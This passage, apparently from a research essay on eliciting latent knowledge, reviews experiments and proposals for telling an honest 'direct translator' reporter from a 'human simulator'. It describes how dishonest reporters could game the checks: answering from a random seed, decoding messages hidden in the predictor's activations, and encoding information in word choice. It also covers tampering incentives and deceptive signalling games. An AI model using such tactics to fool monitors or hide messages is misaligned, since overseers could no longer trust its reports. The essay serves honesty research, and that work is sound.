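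There is some evidence from stories with false beliefs, including Noor's. The last token again carried a label in the middle layers (33 to 51) and the word itself later (after layer 59). Changing whether a character saw the event also changed the predicted belief. However, the subspaces that carried this information were quite different from those in the restaurant stories. A direction found with Bob and Carla may therefore have no effect in the vault story, even if the model answers both kinds of question by the same steps.

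The account also has yet to pass a harder test. When the stories had three characters, three containers and three drinks, the three models could still answer questions if there were no sentences about visibility, but none could answer reliably when those sentences were added.

### One place for the colour and another for the question

Steele and colleagues asked about both the fact and the belief. Their texts state that a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue. The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

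The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a small subspace that controlled one of these answers, then tested it on the other. The subspace kept 87 to 95 percent of its effect on average in the main tests, which used three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers call this subspace a value slot. It controls which colour the model gives, and works the same way whether the colour is real or only believed.

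In a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the activations at the colour words could identify perfectly whether a colour came from the sentence about Anna or the one about reality. But the slot that controls the answer doesn't depend on that information.

The model chooses between fact and belief at a different position, the end of the question. Steele and colleagues copied the contents of a small subspace at that position from a text about another object in another colour. In every case, the model's answer switched between the two colours in its own text. If the subspace had carried a colour, the answer would have been the other text's colour. One subspace switches the answer to Anna's belief and another switches it to reality, and each produces at most 28 percent of the other's effect. Removing the belief subspace from ordinary runs of OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy on questions about belief from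 95.6 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace made almost no difference.

These switches, or routers, could confuse a researcher working on the vault. Suppose she patches one so that the model answers about the diamond when she asks about the guard. The picture and the scale won't change, but the answer may, which also happens with a belief variable. The following comparison, derived for the vault, separates them:

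| Night | Guard's predicted answer | Belief changed to "gone" | Question switched to the diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | "yes" | "no" | "yes" |
| Photograph over the lens, diamond taken | "yes" | "no" | "no" |
| Old footage of an empty pedestal | "no" | "no" | "yes" |

The switch changes the answer only when the guard is wrong, so a researcher testing a candidate belief variable should include a quiet night, when the switch has no effect.

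Anna's belief is also simpler than the guard's because the text states it. In other stories used by Steele and colleagues, models had to infer a belief from what the character saw. A subspace found using stated beliefs kept at least 74 percent of its effect on inferred beliefs in untuned models, but only 47 percent in a version of Qwen trained to follow instructions. Changing which event the character saw changed the predicted belief in about 99 percent of cases.

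The experiments used a small set of sentence patterns, and some controls were weak. For example, copying the belief switch into a question that already asked about belief should have changed nothing, but it partly disrupted Qwen's answers.

### When a fact gets into someone else's belief

If a model has a separate route from facts to predicted reports, it will sometimes predict that people say things they have no way of knowing. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes errors of this kind in models from several families. A model that has learned that the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey, and is told that James believes it is in Los Angeles, can answer "New Jersey" when asked what James believes. It can also make the opposite mistake and answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final is.

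Mechanist is an automated research system whose agents run on Claude Opus 4.7. It ranked the attention heads of Pythia-1B, a small open model, by their importance for the two questions, then set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero.

| Heads set to zero | Right about James's belief | Right about the fact, after reading James's belief |
|---|---|---|
| none | 86% | 78% |
| one head in layer 4 | 34% | 71% |
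| three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 100% | 21% |

Answers about James improved when the three heads for facts stopped working. Wang and colleagues attribute the errors to interference between two computations. If so, the three heads normally pull the model's answers about James toward the truth, which would be a separate route.

Without its heads for facts, Pythia may be doing little more than copying the city from the prompt. The prompt in the World Cup example names only one city, so a model that repeats it will always be right about James and wrong about the fact. Steele and colleagues measured how much copying can help. When the text contained two colours, a model with 3 billion parameters was right on only 28 percent of questions about what one person thinks another believes. With one colour in the text, it was right on 94 percent. Repeating the Pythia experiment with both cities in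 the prompt would show how much of the result comes from copying.

Setting a head to zero also doesn't produce any of the four combinations that the vault test needs, so nobody can calculate a direct effect from the table.

### Tests built for latent knowledge

A better experiment could build on two older projects, both from 2023. The vault programs by Roger and colleagues include seen and unseen outcomes, but no reports from people. The quirky models give conflicting answers for Alice and Bob, but they don't separately predict an event that one of the two might have seen.

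Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, used the quirky models to test what they present as a way of getting correct answers out of models that give wrong ones. The method has three steps:

1. It adds each possible answer to a question, and looks for features in the activations that respond more to the correct answer than to the others.
2. It strengthens and weakens each feature slightly, and keeps those that make the correct answer more probable.
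3. It adds the remaining features to the model's activations and lets the model answer.

Every step uses the correct answer, so the method as described can only be run by someone who already has that answer and doesn't need to elicit it. High accuracy is also unsurprising, because the researchers choose each push to favour the right answer.

Park and colleagues offer a proof that any feature surviving the second step shows latent knowledge, but it never uses the fact that the answer is true. The same argument would therefore show that the model has latent knowledge of a false answer. The proof also assumes that if a small push makes an answer more probable, some larger push will make it the most probable answer, which doesn't follow.

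The arithmetic is unreliable too:

| Method | Stated average accuracy | Average of the six results in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| MechELK | 84.7% | 83.4% |
| CCS, an earlier method that compares contrasting statements | 78.5% | 74.0% |
| Ordinary probes | 75.6% | 68.4% |

Park and colleagues also describe a drop in false positives from 28.4 to 12.7 percent as a 34 percent reduction, but the reduction is 55 percent. MechELK therefore provides little evidence that anyone can find what a model knows without already knowing the answer. It provides no evidence about whether an internal variable can affect a model's prediction of what people will report other than through its prediction of events, because it measures neither prediction.

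### The missing comparison

Each of these experiments contains part of the test.

| Work | What the researchers changed (Z) | What they measured | What they held fixed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | directions for truth and belief | a character's belief and actions (R) | nothing | what is really in the pitcher |
| Prakash and colleagues | labels and visibility | a character's belief (R) | labels at the drinks, in some runs | what is really in the cup |
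| Steele and colleagues | the colour slot and the switches | the fact and the belief (R), in separate questions | nothing | the belief with the evidence held fixed |
| Wang and colleagues | attention heads | the fact and the belief (R), in separate questions | nothing | patches from another run, and the evidence |
| Park and colleagues | features that favour the correct answer | the model's own answer | nothing | an event and a person's report |
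| Roger and colleagues | no internal variable | measurements (W) and the diamond (U) | nothing | a person's report |
| Quirky models | no internal variable | answers for Alice and Bob (R) | nothing | an event and the evidence for it |

A small addition to Noor's story would provide all four variables. Suppose she never sees the milk being poured and goes only by the label on the carton. The text states which milk the dairy put into the carton, and the model has to predict the label. Z is the milk put into the carton, W is the predicted label, U is what a laboratory would find in the pitcher, and R is the model's prediction of what Noor will say. Nobody seems to have run this version, so the results below are deduced from the story.

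| Run | Laboratory's result | Noor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Almond milk, label left alone | almond | "almond" |
| Milk changed to soy, label left alone | soy | "soy" |
| Milk changed to soy, label held at almond | soy | "almond" |
| Almond milk, label changed to soy | almond | "soy" |

If the model predicted in the third run that Noor would answer "soy", the milk would be affecting that prediction by a route that doesn't go through the label. The researcher could then give the unpatched model a text about a carton with the wrong label, to see whether it makes the same mistake.

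She could score the runs more precisely with artificial data, because she could calculate the right prediction. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes such an experiment on a transformer that represents the beliefs of interacting agents. The researchers replaced the model's representation of one agent's belief with a representation from another sequence, then compared the model's joint prediction with the Bayesian prediction for the new combination of beliefs. Replacing only part of the belief moved the prediction only part of the way toward the Bayesian one. To adapt this experiment for the test, she would also need to patch the representations of the events that the agents observe.

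### From characters to overseers

Bob's belief about a cup is much simpler to predict than an overseer's report, because the text contains the word "coffee" and the model can answer by finding it. In the vault example, the model must forecast the picture before it can predict what the guard thinks, and there may be no word to look up. The lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found may help models read stories but contribute little to forecasts. They are more likely to matter if the model writes down its forecast of events before it predicts the report.

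The facts in a story also differ from a model's prediction about the world. Zhu and colleagues treat the truth of the story as the model's own belief. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a language model's beliefs depend much more on context than a person's do, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A direction for "true in this story" may not be the one a model uses to forecast what a real camera will show. Even within fiction, the subspaces changed between the restaurant stories and Noor's, so a researcher should look for Z in the forecasts she wants to study.

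The experiments also test only what the character believes. An overseer may misread the screen, guess, or say what the owner wants to hear. None of the experiments on characters' beliefs gives anyone a reason to lie, so they can't separate a belief variable from a variable for willingness to tell the truth. Researchers could use the guard in the insurance swindle and ask the model what he thinks, what he will say, and whether he will lock the vault, applying the same patch before each question.

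## Can the test be used to select or train an honest reporter?

The experiments on Bob, Noor and Anna measured models that nobody had trained to do well on those measurements. A researcher might also try to use the test to select or train an honest reporter. Setting the diamond to "gone" while holding the picture fixed changes a direct translator's answer but not a human simulator's, so she could train many reporters and keep one that passes, or add the test's result to the training loss.

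Using the test to select or train a reporter makes a pass less informative. Suppose that every direct translator passes, and so does one human simulator in a hundred. If a developer trains a single reporter and thinks it equally likely to be either kind, a pass raises the probability that it is a direct translator to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.005), or 99 percent. But if her training method produces only human simulators, and she keeps training new ones until one passes, she will get a passing human simulator after about 100 attempts on average. Training on the test's result is a much faster way to search for a reporter that passes, because each step adjusts the reporter's weights to improve its score.

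Causal measurements can be used for training. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) trains sparse autoencoders this way, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a small number of active features. It adds a term to the loss that rewards features for having causal effects, using interventions of randomly varied strength, and the resulting features have predictable effects when researchers change them. But if a reporter were trained this way, a dishonest one might be able to earn the same reward as an honest one.

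### Penalising reporters that read late activations

A predictor computes the picture last, after working out where the diamond is, so a direct translator doesn't need the picture. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider letting the reporter choose which activations to read and penalising it for all the computation that went into them. The penalty also covers the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could avoid it by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing the predictor's computation itself.

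In their example, a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips after he has gone. The direct translator can answer "no" once the predictor has inferred the theft. The human simulator can't answer "no" until the predictor has inferred the rip, because the rip is what people will notice.

The counterexample is the careful robber again, whose tampering with the camera settles what people will believe before it is clear whether he will steal. A reporter can save computation by answering as soon as it has established either one. Here are two training nights with invented costs, on both of which the people labelling the data are right:

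| Training night | Right answer | Steps until the diamond's fate is clear | Steps until people's belief is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen rips after the theft | "no" | 20 | 80 |
| A robber tampers undetectably, then leaves without the diamond | "yes" | 30 | 10 |

The direct translator needs 50 steps in total, the human simulator needs 90, and a mixed reporter, which uses whichever fact comes first, needs 30. All three answer correctly, so the penalty favours the mixed reporter. On a night when the careful robber takes the diamond, the mixed reporter outputs "yes" at step 10.

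Several entries in the Alignment Research Center's contest use other ways to limit what the reporter reads. One version trains another model to reconstruct the picture from the activations that the reporter reads, and penalises the reporter if the reconstruction succeeds. This has the same weakness, since on some nights the activations that reveal people's beliefs may carry a lower penalty than those that reveal the truth. Fixing in advance which activations the reporter reads would prevent it from switching between the two from night to night. But a predictor might store its conclusions as something like a list of sentences, with the one about the diamond in a different place each time. A direct translator then couldn't use a fixed set of activations either.

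### Rewarding sensitivity

A direct translator's answers differ between the two worlds with the same picture, so another possible reward would favour reporters whose answers respond more to changes in the predictor's state.

According to the Alignment Research Center, a human simulator can earn this reward by using the state as a random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates apparently random choices. Suppose people who see the diamond on the screen are 90 percent sure that it is there. The reporter uses some irrelevant digits in the activations to choose its answer, and says "gone" on one such night in ten. On easy nights people are certain, so the reporter never answers at random and its training answers are all correct.

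If the reporter draws a fresh answer whenever the state changes, its answer changes with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent, whatever the change was about.

| Change to the state, with the picture held | Direct translator changes its answer | Random-seed reporter changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| diamond gone | always | 18% of the time |
| thief's coat a different colour | never | 18% of the time |

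An auditor who includes the coat will spot the random seed at once. She could also use the comparison as a reward, but she would have to know which change to the state removes the diamond. If she knows that, she can read from the predictor whether the diamond is still there, and she hardly needs a reporter for this question. She might still hope that a reporter trained this way answers honestly about things she can't locate, but that is much like hoping that honesty on easy nights carries over to hard ones.

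A cleverer version rewards the reporter when its answers help a second model predict the predictor's activations. Random answers should help little if the second model has limited computing power. But the reporter can encode information in its choice of words. Even if the rules allow only a few possible answers and require them to be consistent, it may still be able to do so in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. The Alignment Research Center considered it a substantial extra assumption that a reporter could do this, and gave prizes to entries that only such strategies could defeat.

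### Letting the reporter define the intervention

Abram Demski won a prize for a proposal much closer to the vault test. The version in the contest results works like this:

1. Take a night and question the reporter about it.
2. Pick one answer to change, such as "the diamond is there" to "the diamond is gone".
3. Find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
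4. Recompute everything that comes later in the predictor's computation.
5. Ask the reporter other questions, and have a person judge whether the answers are plausible.

Demski (2022), in *ELK Thought Dump*, adds that nobody tells the reporter which change it is looking at, so it has to answer each question by examining the predictor. This is attractive because the person knows something the reporter doesn't. She asked for a theft, so she knows the diamond is gone, however confusing the night's events may be.

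The following results are derived for the example of a quiet night in the vault, where the model also forecasts the scale.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that produces "gone" | the diamond's location | the picture |
| Predicted picture afterwards | empty pedestal | empty pedestal |
| Predicted scale reading afterwards | no weight | full weight |
| Reporter's answer about the scale | "no weight" | "no weight" |

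A judge who hears only the answers can't tell the reporters apart. The human simulator says "no weight" because that is what a person would conclude from an empty pedestal. But the researcher can check this answer against the predictor's own forecast and see that they conflict.

She can also ask for a theft that leaves the picture unchanged. A plain human simulator uses only the record and the picture, so no change elsewhere can make it answer "gone" if both stay the same. This is R(z1, W(z0)) again, except that R is now the reporter's answer and the reporter helps determine z1.

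The judge may be wrong about causes. For proposals of this kind, Demski suggests listing the causal stories people find possible and averaging the penalty over them, weighted by probability. A reporter whose answers fit only improbable stories is probably a bad one.

He also points out that some models infer earlier events from later ones, which is a problem for ordinary patching. If the record mentions that a jeweller bought the diamond the next morning, a predictor may infer the theft from the sale. Changing "sold" in its activations then changes "stolen", although a sale in the morning can't cause a theft the night before. Step 4 therefore recomputes what the predictor infers from the change, which isn't always what the change would cause. The effect of Z on W in the mediation test has the same problem. A record that states the night's events in order makes the model less likely to infer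 them from later ones.

The Alignment Research Center's first objection is that a reporter may be non-local, meaning that each answer depends on many parts of the predictor and that which parts matter varies from night to night. It is then unclear what a small, clean change to one fact would look like.

### Notes hidden in the predictor

The other objection is more damaging. A reporter could monitor one small part of the predictor's state, which the Alignment Research Center calls the signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter decodes the alteration as a message, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and gives the answers a person would give under that supposition.

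Suppose really removing the diamond requires changing 400 activations and writing the message requires changing 5, so the rule in step 3 picks the message. The reporter's answers are then perfectly consistent with each other, but they reveal nothing about what the predictor has computed.

Demski found the same flaw. He points out that such a reporter would look suspicious, because it always reads the same place whatever the question, and asks whether this could lead to a repair. It might, but a reporter could also spread its messages over many places. Other repairs run into similar trouble:

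| Repair | How a message could survive |
|---|---|
| Add random noise after the change | The state contains many copies of it |
| Add noise and penalise the number of activations changed | Really removing the diamond takes even more changes than writing the copies |
| Have one reporter make the change and another answer | Both reporters use the same code |
| Compress the state before the second reporter reads it | The message is part of something that affects the prediction |

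Noise may also hurt the direct translator more than the human simulator, because it can change facts that the direct translator reports. None of these repairs fully prevents cheating, but each makes it harder, which may still help in practice.

In the vault, the forecast of the scale's reading provides one more check. A message in an unused part of the state leaves that forecast at full weight, so it doesn't look like a theft to anyone who reads the forecast. But a reporter could learn during training to change the forecast along with the message. The researcher can check forecasts of further unseen outcomes, but the reporter can learn to change those too.

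She could also change the input instead of the activations, by rewriting the night's record and letting the predictor run normally. Every state she gets this way is one the predictor can reach by itself, and the reporter has no chance to leave a message because she writes the record. But the changes may have to be larger, and some states she could produce by patching will correspond to no record.

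The drawback is that the theft now has to appear in the record. If it appears plainly, people who read the record will know about it, and a human simulator will output "gone" too. The researcher could stage a theft whose description only she understands, and label it correctly. But a reporter trained on many such labels may learn to simulate *her*, with her inside knowledge, and still fail on thefts that she doesn't understand. Changing the activations seemed to avoid this problem, because she could stipulate a theft on any night without understanding how anyone carried it out.

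### Removing the incentive to tamper

A related method changes the reward an agent gets for its actions. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. They train an agent on the reward its action would earn if the delicate part were as it would have been under a default action. In the notation used for the vault, this reward is the nested counterfactual R(z1, W(z0)), where Z is the action, W is the delicate part and R is the reward. It equals the action's pure direct effect plus a constant, so the agent maximises that effect.

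Suppose a SmartVault earns 1 point if the picture shows the diamond, and the camera's lens is the delicate part. The numbers are invented.

| Action | Chance that the diamond stays | Ordinary reward | Reward with the lens held uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| lock the doors | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| put a photograph over the lens | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |

The system covers the lens under the ordinary reward and locks the doors under the path-specific one. But if it can also replay old footage through the video cable, and nobody has listed the cable as delicate, doing so earns 1 point under both rewards. The method therefore depends on a complete list of pathways, as the mediation test does.

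Farquhar and colleagues tried it in a small game where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if he were still standing there, so it expects no points from the short way and takes the long one. If he ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short way.

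Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a system that recommends articles to people whose tastes shift toward whatever they read. Path-specific training slowed the shift without much loss of accuracy but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some shift. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They say stability is hard to prove.

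The designers also need a causal graph, a sensible default action and a way to observe the delicate part. When there is more than one time step, the ordinary state of the world is usually a recanting witness, so experiments can't measure the path-specific effect without further assumptions, though a simulation can.

Cutting a route can also remove the incentive to communicate. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested the method on two signalling games. In one, a weak player can pretend to be strong by defending instead of retreating. It gets 2 points if nobody attacks it and 1 for doing what suits its type, so it earns 2 by bluffing and 1 by being honest. It learned to be honest when the route through the opponent's decision was removed. In the other game, a player sees a number and earns points only by influencing another player's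 bet on it. Removing that influence gave the first player no reason to prefer any message, so it learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues got honest and useful play in both games by rejecting any policy that their check found deceptive, but the check tries every possible situation, which is feasible only in a tiny game.

A later method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*, 2025), removes the agent's incentive to control anything beyond the current step, including later rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets for its current action.

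A human simulator has a low loss because it predicts the labels, not because it has an incentive to influence them. If people label all the nights before the reporter answers, its answers can't affect the labels, so path-specific training has no causal path to remove. Path-specific training suits the part of the SmartVault that chooses actions better.

### Changing the data

Two proposals from 2026 do not use the reporter's internals. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model on several levels of oversight, each labelled with its level, and then asks the model for the answers an ideal evaluator would give. In the vault example, the training labels might come from guards with one, two and ten cameras, and the researcher would then ask for the answers of a guard with a million.

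The Alignment Research Center discussed a similar idea in 2022. It worried that the model might learn who would plausibly produce the data at each grade. A grade that no real process could produce would then have no sensible meaning, and the model might treat it as a clerical error.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose marking the difference between facts and reports in the training data. "The guard said that the diamond is there" would be recorded as a person's claim. "The diamond is there" would be a separate statement, whose probability the predictor has to estimate from all the evidence. The training would never use the consequences of a prediction as feedback. So far they give only requirements for the program that would sort the data, and they accept that the wording of a factual statement doesn't determine its meaning.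 The mediation test could help check whether the predictor treats the two kinds of statement differently.

The Alignment Research Center itself moved on to asking *why* a predictor expects a diamond to stay where it is, to detect when a prediction arises for a different reason. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* acknowledges that this approach still lacks an adequate notion of an explanation.

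### A single audit

If the researcher trains a reporter on easy nights in the ordinary way, tests it once, and never trains on the result, the random seed and the hidden messages become much less worrying. Training didn't reward the reporter for changing its answers or decoding altered activations, so it is very unlikely to do either. The researcher also chooses the patch herself, from labelled nights, so the reporter can't pick an easier one.

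The objection about careful robbers still applies. A reporter may have learned to answer from whichever fact comes first because doing so was quick, even without a penalty on late reading. It would pass on nights when the diamond's fate becomes clear early, so the audit also needs nights when it doesn't. Non-local storage and backward reasoning are as troublesome in an audit as in training, because they come from the predictor, not from the pressure on the reporter. If the researcher can't find a clean change to the diamond, her test is inconclusive, and she shouldn't count it as a pass.

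Retrying is a mild form of training. If one human simulator in a hundred passes by luck, as assumed earlier, ten independent attempts give about a 10 percent chance that at least one passes. She can limit this risk by deciding beforehand how many reporters to test and publishing every result. If she wants to train on patched activations, she should keep a different kind of test for the end, such as thefts staged behind a photograph. These involve no patches, so a reporter that has learned to recognise patches, perhaps because patched states look unnatural, could not use that to pass.
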